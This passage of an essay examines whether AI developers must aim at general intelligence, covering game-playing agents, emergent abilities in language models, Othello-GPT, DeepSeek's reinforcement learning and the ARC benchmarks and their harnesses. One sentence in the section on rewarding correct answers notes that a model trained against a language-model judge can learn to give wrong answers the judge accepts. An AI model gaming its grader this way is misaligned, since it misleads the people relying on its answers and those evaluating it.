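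"Some reward" is a low standard, since an agent could earn it by meeting the goal for a moment. The effect of further training is better evidence. About 30 minutes of training on a new task could greatly improve the agent's results, while an agent that started from scratch often learned nothing useful.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, tested whether an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) could learn a new task within minutes. The team added rules about what happens when objects meet, and often hid them from the agent. For example, a yellow sphere that comes near a black cube might disappear and leave a purple cube behind. An agent that needs a purple cube has to discover this by trying different combinations.

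During training, AdA got up to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every attempt, but AdA kept its memory. In testing, its weights stayed fixed, so any improvement from one attempt to the next had to come from that memory. On 30 held-out, hand-designed tasks, AdA adapted about as quickly as trained human players.

Both teams' choice of tasks shows that they aimed at generality. But AdA's developers did not program it to experiment with objects or reward it separately for exploring. It learned to explore because hidden rules and repeated attempts made exploration useful. The result supports Silver and colleagues' claim that reward can produce abilities nobody rewarded directly. It also supports Chollet's demand that developers aim at general ability, since AdA's developers built an environment that required it.

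It is harder to judge how general AdA was. Its world could contain more than 10^40 different tasks, but a few ingredients can combine in a large number of ways. Shannon's 10^120 possible continuations, for example, all belong to the single game of chess. AdA's tasks shared the same controls, physics and simple objects, so its success doesn't show that it could have learned an Atari game as quickly.

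### Playing unfamiliar video games

Commercial video games are a harder test because different companies design them, each with its own graphics, menus and rules. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent of the same name that plays such games. It sees the screen, follows instructions in ordinary language, and uses a keyboard and mouse. The team started with Gemini, Google's language model, which can also interpret images. They trained it first on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

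SIMA 2 trained on seven commercial games and three research environments. The team then tested it on two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game first available in June 2024. SIMA 2 managed 26 of 50 types of task in Minecraft, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, managed two. In both games, SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's.

The team also recruited people who had played video games before, but not Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts at a selection of tasks, these players succeeded about 19 percent of the time in Minecraft and 32 percent in ASKA. The team thinks SIMA 2's initial ability approaches that of the players, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. The players often ran out of time, whereas the agent more often failed because it explored poorly. The players also learned the basics of a game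 within two or three tasks.

The SIMA team also tested Gemini without game training. The smaller version succeeded on 3.2 percent of tasks in the training environments, and the larger one on 7.0 percent. The developers concluded that skill at acting in such worlds is "not an emergent property" of current training on language and images. This is evidence against the emergence thesis for the models they tested, though not necessarily for later ones.

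Game training alone was not enough either. SIMA 1 learned from games without Gemini's wider knowledge, and it struggled to recognize even a campfire in a new game. SIMA 2's breadth seems to come from combining game training with that knowledge, though its game training was also more varied than SIMA 1's. Minecraft is not entirely new to SIMA 2, because Gemini learned from the internet, which has a great deal of material about the game.

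Adding this skill weakened others. SIMA 2 scored about 15 percent lower than the original Gemini on a test of competition mathematics and about 20 percent lower on one of graduate-level science. The developers call these losses modest. Whether an agent that gains one ability by losing some of another has become more general depends on how much weight someone gives each ability.

Other recent agents have produced similar results, though the tests differ. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate players in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. In the best case, its success rate on games outside that collection was 52 percent higher than that of models trained from scratch. This gain is relative, so it could mean an improvement from 25 to 38 percent.

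*Game-TARS* (2025) reports near-human or better results on most of a set of unfamiliar browser games, but counts only the best of five attempts. An agent with a 30 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in five about 83 percent of the time, but the 30 percent would matter more to anyone relying on the agent.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained a fairly small model to copy handwritten programs that played two or three browser games. On the first task of two other games, the model succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 runs, while the best comparison models succeeded in 19 and 12. Transfer therefore doesn't always require training on a thousand games, at least when the games are similar and the task comes early.

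### Separating the goal from the computation

These agents became broader as developers trained them on more varied tasks, but the broader agents often also had larger networks and more data. AdA's developers found that a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of tasks all affected how well the agent adapted. This is some evidence that variety matters as well as size, but it doesn't show whether developers need to aim at generality, because they could train an agent on many games just to do well at those games.

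*D2E* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. Its developers trained one model on several games and others on a single game each to identify a player's key presses from video. In Battlefield 6, which the broad model had not trained on, it identified 63 percent of the keys correctly and matched or slightly outperformed the specialist. But training on several games may also have given the broad model more data, and identifying someone else's actions is easier than choosing good ones.

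A better experiment would give three teams the same network, computation and hours of play:

| Team | Training games | How the team chooses between designs |
|---|---|---|
| A | One game | Score in that game |
| B | 100 games | Total score in those games |
| C | The same 100 games | Success on a separate set of unfamiliar games |

Independent testers would then give all three agents new games and the same short time to learn them. The games should also be unfamiliar to the developers, as they are meant to be in ARC-AGI-3, a recent benchmark of small interactive games. If B did better than A, variety would be the likely reason. If C did better than B, it would probably be because C's developers had aimed at generality.

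Repeating the experiment with ten times as much computation would help to show whether aiming at generality is necessary or only speeds up progress. Suppose that B first succeeded on 30 percent of the new games and C on 40 percent, and that B reached 42 percent with the extra computation. Aiming at generality would then have saved a lot of computation, but it would not have been necessary for that level of success. If B stayed at 30 percent while C kept improving, the case for necessity would be much stronger.

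## Language models: abilities that nobody set as a goal

Language models provide the strongest evidence for the emergence thesis. DQN and AdA learned from rewards for completing tasks, but a language model first learns only to predict text. It can then translate, answer questions and add numbers, although nobody trained it separately for any of these.

### Predicting the next word

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that do come next gives the probability of the whole text:

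p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". The loss for one token is

loss = −log p(actual next token)

and the training objective is to reduce the average loss over a huge quantity of text. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.01, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 0.01 if it gave 0.99. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answers.

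Grammar and common phrases are enough to predict many words, but not the last one in this sentence: "The library had 348 novels and bought another 277, so it now has 625." A model that has learned only grammar can predict that a number comes next. Unless this sum appeared in its training data, a model can reliably give 625 a high probability only by doing the addition.

Learning to add may reduce a language model's average loss very little. If it raises the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.99, but only one token in a million completes a sum, the average loss falls by less than 0.000005. A small network would gain more by using its limited weights for common patterns, while a large one may have room for addition too. This could help explain why language models became better at arithmetic as they grew.

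### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model trained "simply to predict the next word". Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe the training data in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They collected about 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it.

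They then tested GPT-2 on a range of tasks with no further training. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, which matched or beat three of four comparison systems trained on more than 127,000 example questions. On a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, it was 53 percent accurate, up from 19 percent for the best earlier language model.

Radford and colleagues found a likely source of some of these abilities in the training text. One page quoted a remark that a Canadian politician had written in French, then gave the English translation. A model that can translate will predict the English text better, so the many web pages like this one can train a model to translate, even though nobody wrote them for that purpose.

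Radford and colleagues wrote that they wanted "more general systems which can perform many tasks", and they blamed the field's habit of training on single tasks for poor generalization. For this reason, they collected varied text and avoided choosing it to suit any particular test. But generality was not part of the training objective, and they tuned the training by how well the model predicted text it had not seen, not by its scores on the tasks.

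### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

GPT-3, which followed in 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. They put solved examples in the prompt, usually between 10 and 100, added an unsolved case, and let the model continue. Its weights stayed fixed throughout. Researchers call picking up a task this way in-context learning.

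In one puzzle, GPT-3 had to recover a word after a program had put random punctuation marks or spaces between its letters. It solved about 8 percent of these with only an instruction and about 67 percent with 100 examples. When the program had instead moved letters from one end of a word to the other, turning "inevitably" into "lyinevitab", examples raised its score from about 4 to 38 percent. Even with examples, it almost never recovered a word spelled backwards.

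These puzzles are better evidence of untargeted ability than translation is. Brown and colleagues thought such artificial tasks were unlikely to appear in the training text. GPT-3 also scored 65 percent on analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, compared with 57 percent for the average applicant, but this is weaker evidence because the web contains plenty of analogies.

Arithmetic falls in between. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion weights, solved only half of the two-digit problems and fewer than a tenth of the harder ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17. They noticed that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, a mistake that suggests calculation rather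 than recall. However, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of early research on language models, reports that the models were much better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared often in the training text. A model that had fully learned the method would not show this difference.

By 2020, OpenAI's researchers had seen a weaker form of in-context learning in GPT-2, and they built GPT-3 partly to test whether it improved with size. But they did not reward it directly or arrange the training text to teach it. They pointed out that a single document sometimes contains several examples of the same task in a row, so a model that picks up the pattern will predict the later ones better.

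Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognized tasks it had already seen in training. The answer matters for Chollet's definition of intelligence, because a system that learns a new skill from ten examples looks very efficient, but if it already had the skill, the skill came mostly from the vast amount of text it was trained on.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

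Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They argued that nobody could have predicted these emergent abilities by extrapolating from the small models. Arithmetic scores, for example, stayed near zero until models reached 13 billion weights in the GPT-3 family and 68 billion in Google's LaMDA family.

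A plausible explanation for a model's failure can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design or training objective, and proposed a network that reads text in both directions. Google later beat chance with PaLM, which had 540 billion weights and kept the usual design.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. They assumed that a model's chance of getting one token right improves smoothly with its number of weights, N:

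p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. If an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only when every token is right, the chance of a correct answer is roughly p^L. This treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not quite true. The table applies the formula to a five-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
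|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

A model that gets fewer tokens wrong at each step can seem to jump from almost complete failure to success if researchers count only perfect answers. A multiple-choice test can produce a jump too. On a question with two options, the model scores zero while its probability for the right one rises from 0.40 to 0.49, and gets full marks as soon as the probability passes 0.50.

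Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jumps in arithmetic became gradual improvements. They also gave the models many more problems and found that even the smallest did better than chance. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-problem test about 90 percent of the time. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing suitable scores.

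Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They had found that small models' loss on six of the tasks improved while their accuracy stayed near chance. They thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps, partly because it didn't show why they came at one size rather than another.

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute only that abilities appear sharply and unpredictably, so their reply does not weaken the emergence thesis. A model that gets 90 percent of its sums right can add, whether it improved suddenly or gradually, and either way, training it to predict text did not single out addition. Their argument matters more to people trying to forecast what the next model will do. Even for them, an all-or-nothing score is often sensible, since one wrong digit makes a sum incorrect.

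By 2026, neither side had been shown to be entirely right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures and in a network's internal activity during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes several such measures changing abruptly at the same time in small networks. The original claim, however, was about sudden differences between small and large models, not sudden changes while one model trains.

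At least one ability depends on a network's size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an information retrieval task that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. A researcher who adds layers one at a time should therefore see a real threshold. It is unclear how many ordinary abilities depend on a threshold of this kind.

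*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews another objection, by Lu and colleagues, who attributed these abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. Their explanation would reduce a long list of surprising abilities to a few. But in-context learning would still be a very general ability that nobody set as a goal.

### Chess without a chess program

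Chess allows a comparison between systems built to play it and language models, which are trained mainly for other things. Language models presumably learned chess mostly from games and commentary in their training text.

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several language models each play 32 games against chess engines of varying strength. They put the results on the rating scale of Lichess, a chess website. They also built QUEEN, a much smaller language model connected to the network from Leela Chess Zero and trained specifically for chess.

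| Player | Estimated Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Median FIDE Master (a lower title) | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1822 |

QUEEN is nearly 500 points ahead of the best general model, although it has about a thousandth as many weights. Bhaskar and colleagues calculate that it should score about 95 percent against Gemini. QUEEN is weaker than the Leela network it is connected to, which plays at a nearly superhuman level even without searching ahead. Chess engines passed the world champion in 1997, but the general models in this test still play below the level of a typical FIDE Master.

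Setting chess as the goal did not guarantee a good player, however. C1-4B, another small language model trained for chess, lost all 32 games. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the Leela network in an early version of QUEEN with a written description of the board, QUEEN's rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same as C1-4B's. Most of QUEEN's advantage therefore depends on the Leela network, which had already learned chess by playing it.

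Earlier ratings are hard to compare with these because testers used different scales and methods. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the rated models, OpenAI's o3, scored above 611, the average rating of players on chess.com. Its test also measures how well models follow instructions, so a model could have learned a good deal of chess and still do badly.

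The general models did better than QUEEN at explaining their moves. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how accurately each explanation used chess ideas, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.6 Sol itself scored 3.61, Gemini 3.30 and QUEEN 2.76. GPT-5.6 Sol may have favored its own style, but Gemini's lead over QUEEN doesn't depend on that.

Training specifically for chess is clearly the better way to win at chess. But the general models learned to play reasonable chess while also learning to write programs and answer questions about history, which no chess engine can do. OpenAI and Google may have included some chess in the later stages of training, in which case general training alone would account for even less of the models' strength at chess.

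### The board inside Othello-GPT

A model might predict chess moves by imitating common sequences without keeping track of the pieces. Researchers have examined this possibility most closely in Othello, a simpler game in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. One move can flip many discs, and the legal moves depend on the color of every disc.

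*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small network of the same type as GPT-2. Its developers trained it to predict the next move in a game of Othello from a list of the earlier moves. They did not show it a board or tell it the rules, but it almost always predicted legal moves.

To find out how it did this, its developers trained a second network to work out the color of each square from the numbers inside Othello-GPT, and it succeeded. McGrath and colleagues had looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero in a similar way. In both cases, the results proved only that the information was present. To test whether Othello-GPT used it, the developers changed the internal numbers to represent a different board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the predicted moves changed to match, which showed that Othello-GPT was using its internal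 board to choose moves.

The first researchers had looked for black and white discs, and only a fairly complicated second network could find them. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that Othello-GPT records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", depending on whose turn it is. With these categories, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers was enough to read the board. The network had learned a description better suited to predicting both players' moves than the description by color that people naturally use.

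Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models of different designs. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual network.

Othello-GPT is strong evidence that predicting a sequence can lead a network to model whatever produced it. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and every game in the training data followed them. Web text describes a far larger world and contains many mistakes. Also, Othello-GPT only learned which moves are legal, which is much easier than learning which are good.

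### Rewarding correct answers

After training a model to predict text, developers now commonly add a more explicit goal. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, and use reinforcement learning to make correct answers more likely. DeepSeek used this method in 2025 to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

DeepSeek's researchers started with the large language model DeepSeek-V3-Base. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that they skipped the usual first step of training it on worked solutions. They used two rewards. The first was for accuracy, which a program checked by comparing the model's answer with the correct one or by running its code, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The second was for format, and required the model to write its reasoning between two markers before giving its answer.

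In simplified form, the training works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The learning algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. If the correct answer earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer is 0.75 above the average and the others are each 0.25 below it, so the adjustment favors whatever reasoning led to the correct one.

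The model's results improved throughout training, and its answers became longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how it also began to revisit its earlier work, often after writing "wait" or "alternatively". DeepSeek's researchers called one striking example an "aha moment". They had not rewarded the model for long answers or for revisiting its work, so it presumably wrote more because that helped it get more answers right.

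Nobody set these habits as a goal, but reasoning as a whole was one. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers set out to see whether language models could develop reasoning "without any supervised data". They also told the model to write out its reasoning and rewarded it for using the right format. They left it to discover how to reason, but it had some help, because the base model had learned from a great deal of human writing, in which people often correct themselves. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened an existing habit rather than created one.

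The reward also left out things that DeepSeek's researchers cared about. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. This is the problem with shortcuts that Chollet described. The researchers fixed it in the next version, DeepSeek-R1, by specifying more of what they wanted. They began with examples of good reasoning, added a reward for keeping to one language, and later trained the model on human preferences. They reported that starting with examples chosen by people also improved performance.

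This kind of training works best where a program can check the answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) notes that the first projects to follow DeepSeek all concentrated on mathematics and programming. In other subjects, developers often use a second language model to judge the answers. That model's judgments then become the standard, as they do in open-ended searches that use a language model to decide what is interesting. The model being trained can therefore learn to give wrong answers that the judge accepts.

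### Prediction as an account of intelligence

Radford and colleagues developed GPT-2 without defining intelligence, but they had a reason to expect prediction to work. They speculated that a large enough language model would learn to perform the tasks found in text "in order to better predict them". They argued that if a page contains a question followed by its answer, predicting the whole page perfectly includes predicting the answer perfectly. A model with the lowest possible loss on the text would therefore also be as good as possible at the task. They recognized that real training might never get close to that loss.

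Ilya Sutskever, who worked on both GPT-2 and GPT-3, argued more broadly in 2023 interviews that predicting the next word well means understanding whatever produced the text. One of his examples was a detective story that names the criminal at the end. To predict the name, a reader has to follow the clues.

Marcus Hutter had already turned a similar idea into a competition. Since 2006 the Hutter Prize has paid people to compress a fixed extract of Wikipedia, on the theory that good compression requires intelligence. Prediction and compression are closely related, because a program can store a token using about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this number of bits is the same as a language model's loss on the token.

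The original prize file, known as enwik8, contains 100 million bytes. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on it and reported 0.93 bits per byte, compared with a previous best of 0.99. At that rate the file would shrink to about 11.6 million bytes. But GPT-2 could not have won the prize, because the rules also count the size of the program that restores the file, and GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights take up far more space than the original file. OpenAI's researchers improved prediction by making the program much larger, while Hutter's competition rewards short programs, in keeping with the formal measure he developed with Legg.

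The claim that prediction requires understanding is also too strong. A file compressor shortens text by finding repeated strings, and a phone can suggest the next word without any understanding of the text. Understanding may be needed only for the last and hardest improvements in prediction, such as predicting the total in the sentence about the library. How much a model needs also depends on the text it is trained on. A model trained to predict random digits would learn nothing, however large it was, while the web contains explanations, arguments and worked problems by millions of people. Language models therefore show that a narrow training objective can produce broad abilities when the training text already records a great deal of human intelligence, but not that it would do so without such text.

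Whether this idea counts as an account of intelligence depends on how much an account has to explain. It doesn't define intelligence or describe its mechanisms, so it would not satisfy Guan or Deutsch. But it is a stated theory of what prediction requires, and OpenAI's researchers used it to decide what to build. It is structured like Silver and colleagues' claim about reward, with text as the complicated environment. If it does count, the necessity claim holds only in the weak sense that developers need some reason to think their objective will require general ability.

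Building AI may not require even that theory, since someone who wanted only a better autocomplete could have trained the same network on the same text and ended up with the same abilities. But probably nobody would have paid to train a model as large as GPT-3 just for autocomplete, so the theory may have mattered most in persuading people that the experiment was worth the cost.

A more detailed account of intelligence could have discouraged the researchers who built language models. In 2021, a year after GPT-3 was released, Silver and colleagues still defined intelligence in a way that ruled out prediction alone as a route to it, but language models went on to acquire a wide range of abilities. Silver and colleagues were partly right, though, since DeepSeek's researchers greatly improved a model's reasoning by training it with a reward after it had learned to predict.

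## ARC and laboratory targets: whether a measure of intelligence steers research

Chollet published his definition of intelligence in November 2019 together with ARC, a test based on it. He wanted a measure that would serve as a "North Star" for AI research. OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3 the following year, and most of the field followed their direction instead. Developers have had seven years since ARC's release to work toward it, ignore it, or solve it while pursuing other goals.

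### What an ARC task asks for

In an ARC task, a person sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, but a single row is enough to show the idea. In this made-up task, 0 stands for an empty cell and every other digit for a color.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
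| Demonstration 1 | 2 0 0 5 | 0 0 2 5 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 2 0 5 0 | 0 0 2 5 0 |
| Test | 2 0 0 0 0 5 | ? |

The rule "move the 2 two cells to the right" fits the first demonstration but not the second. "Slide the 2 until it touches the 5" fits both and gives 0 0 0 0 2 5. People find this easy because they already think of the 2 as an object that stays the same when it moves.

Most of ARC's design follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. A system is less efficient if it needs more experience to learn a skill, so each task offers only 3.3 demonstrations on average. The definition also takes prior knowledge into account, so Chollet listed what the tasks assume. A solver should know that objects persist and affect each other by contact, recognize that some changes look goal-directed, be able to count and compare small numbers, and understand basic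 geometry such as symmetry. No task requires language or facts about the world. Every task has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 600 evaluation tasks private. He avoided generating most tasks with a program because anyone who worked out how the program operated could solve every task it produced.

Chollet also wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach the test. He recommended program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a set of examples. A researcher would first write a small programming language whose basic instructions express ideas such as objects and symmetry. Chollet considered this step critical to progress in general AI.

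### Methods invented for the prize

The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, used roughly the approach Chollet had recommended. It tried combinations of handwritten grid operations and solved about 20 percent of the private tasks.

In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, an organization that now runs the tests and pays for solutions. The best team that year reached 55.5 percent. The leading teams relied on test-time training, which changes a network's weights while it is taking the test:

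1. The program hides the output of one demonstration and treats it as a practice problem, then does the same with each of the others.
2. It makes more practice problems by rotating, reflecting and recoloring the grids.
3. It trains the network on these problems and has it answer the real one.
4. It restores the original weights before the next task.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Test-time training lets a system keep learning from new examples. Three demonstrations give three practice problems, and the eight ways of rotating and reflecting a grid turn those into 24, not counting recoloring. This continued learning is close to what both Chollet and Wang wanted, although the system discards what it learned from each task before starting the next.

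ARC Prize introduced a harder set of grids, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and renamed the original ARC-AGI-1. It had confirmed that at least two people without special training could solve each new task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organization's technical report, lists 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition. The best entry solved 24 percent of the private tasks at $0.20 per task. The winning team, from Nvidia, had trained its network on many artificial puzzles. Chollet had tried to choose tasks that would make such training difficult, since unlimited practice can raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent.

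Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, the most direct attempt to build an ARC solver from an account of intelligence. The title states their theory, and AlexNot uses no neural networks. For each task, it evolves short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, on the view that a rule such as "slide until contact" captures more than a stored list of answers. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks for $0.000035 each, less than 1/5,000 of what the 2025 winner spent per task. Combined with that winner's entry, it scored 31.53 percent on the competition's leaderboard. A related program rediscovered equations from physics and biology, so the method is not confined to grids.

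AlexNot shows that a theory can produce a readable program that needs little compute and has some general ability, but people can also arrive at a low-compute program while looking for something else. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data in about four hours on one chip. Its developers had wanted a scoring function to guide an evolutionary search. That didn't work as well as they had hoped, but the model they built to supply candidate answers turned out to be useful. By the company's figures, the network solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and about 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

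### General models overtake the entrants

At first, language models did as badly on ARC as Chollet had expected. According to ARC Prize, GPT-3 solved none of the tasks in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much more capable OpenAI model, solved about 5 percent in 2024. The models had learned to translate and do arithmetic by predicting text, but had gained very little skill with unfamiliar grids.

The change came in December 2024 with o3, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason. A preview version scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, at about $20 a task by ARC Prize's first estimate. With 172 times as much computation, it reached 87.5 percent. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks had scored 97 and 98 percent.

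This result counts against Chollet's 2019 forecast about deep learning and, less strongly, against the view that developers must aim at a measure of general ability to improve that ability. The main method behind the new models, rewarding correct answers, developed largely around mathematics and programming. Entrants who had concentrated on ARC for years were well behind these models.

The two groups competed on unequal terms, though. ARC Prize strictly limits the computation that competition entries can use, and their 20 cents a task is a hundredth of what o3 cost. Chollet's formula leaves out computing power, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots every score against its cost, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. Wang had argued for something similar. By that standard the entrants did better than their scores suggest, but cost will stop being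 a reason to prefer their methods if somebody makes the stronger one cheap.

Many entrants have since adopted general models. In its review of the leading entries in a 2026 competition, ARC Prize described one that used the organizers' template, which was built around a language model that OpenAI had released for anyone to use. The entrant had added many extra components, but the best run had all of them turned off, which is consistent with Sutton's argument.

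### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces single puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes. About 500 members of the public played the games beforehand. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

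ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but this doesn't mean a typical person would score 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

The first models did far worse than that.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
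| March 2026, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Standard | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Standard | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | Not stated | 100% |

Newer models did not immediately improve. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

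A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It describes the game to the model, carries out the model's moves, and determines how much the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each action, so a model that works out on its fortieth move that blue switches open doors has to write this in its notes or work it out again later. In July, OpenAI found that this harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and condenses a long history into a summary.

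ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's 62.7 percent run cost about $26,000 and its 99.9 percent run cost less, about $19,000. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, not counting bonuses. It also estimated that running their brains on household electricity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models used different harnesses. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

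The TNW headline goes a little too far, because the model mattered too. Between July and September, the best score from an OpenAI model on the Standard harness rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. And when OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol much the same help with memory that Astra later had, its score on the public games rose only from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. But the makers of the Strands Agents toolkit say their own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. If an independent test confirmed that figure, the harness would look much more important.

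Chollet's definition raises the question of whether a harness should count as part of the system. Anything that developers add just for ARC is built-in knowledge, which his formula counts against the system. But OpenAI trained its models to keep their private reasoning and had already built both memory features into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Taking those features away tests the model under conditions it was not trained for, somewhat like testing a person who forgets everything but their notes after each move. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, but it now publishes both results.

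OpenAI's complaint probably contributed to that. If so, OpenAI influenced the measure more than the measure influenced OpenAI. The features that raised Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent came from OpenAI's work on products, not from an attempt to satisfy Chollet's definition.

### Practice for the test

High scores are weaker evidence of general ability if developers trained for the test, and some did. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. This was within the rules, since Chollet published those tasks for developers to use, but nobody reported how the same model would have done without them.

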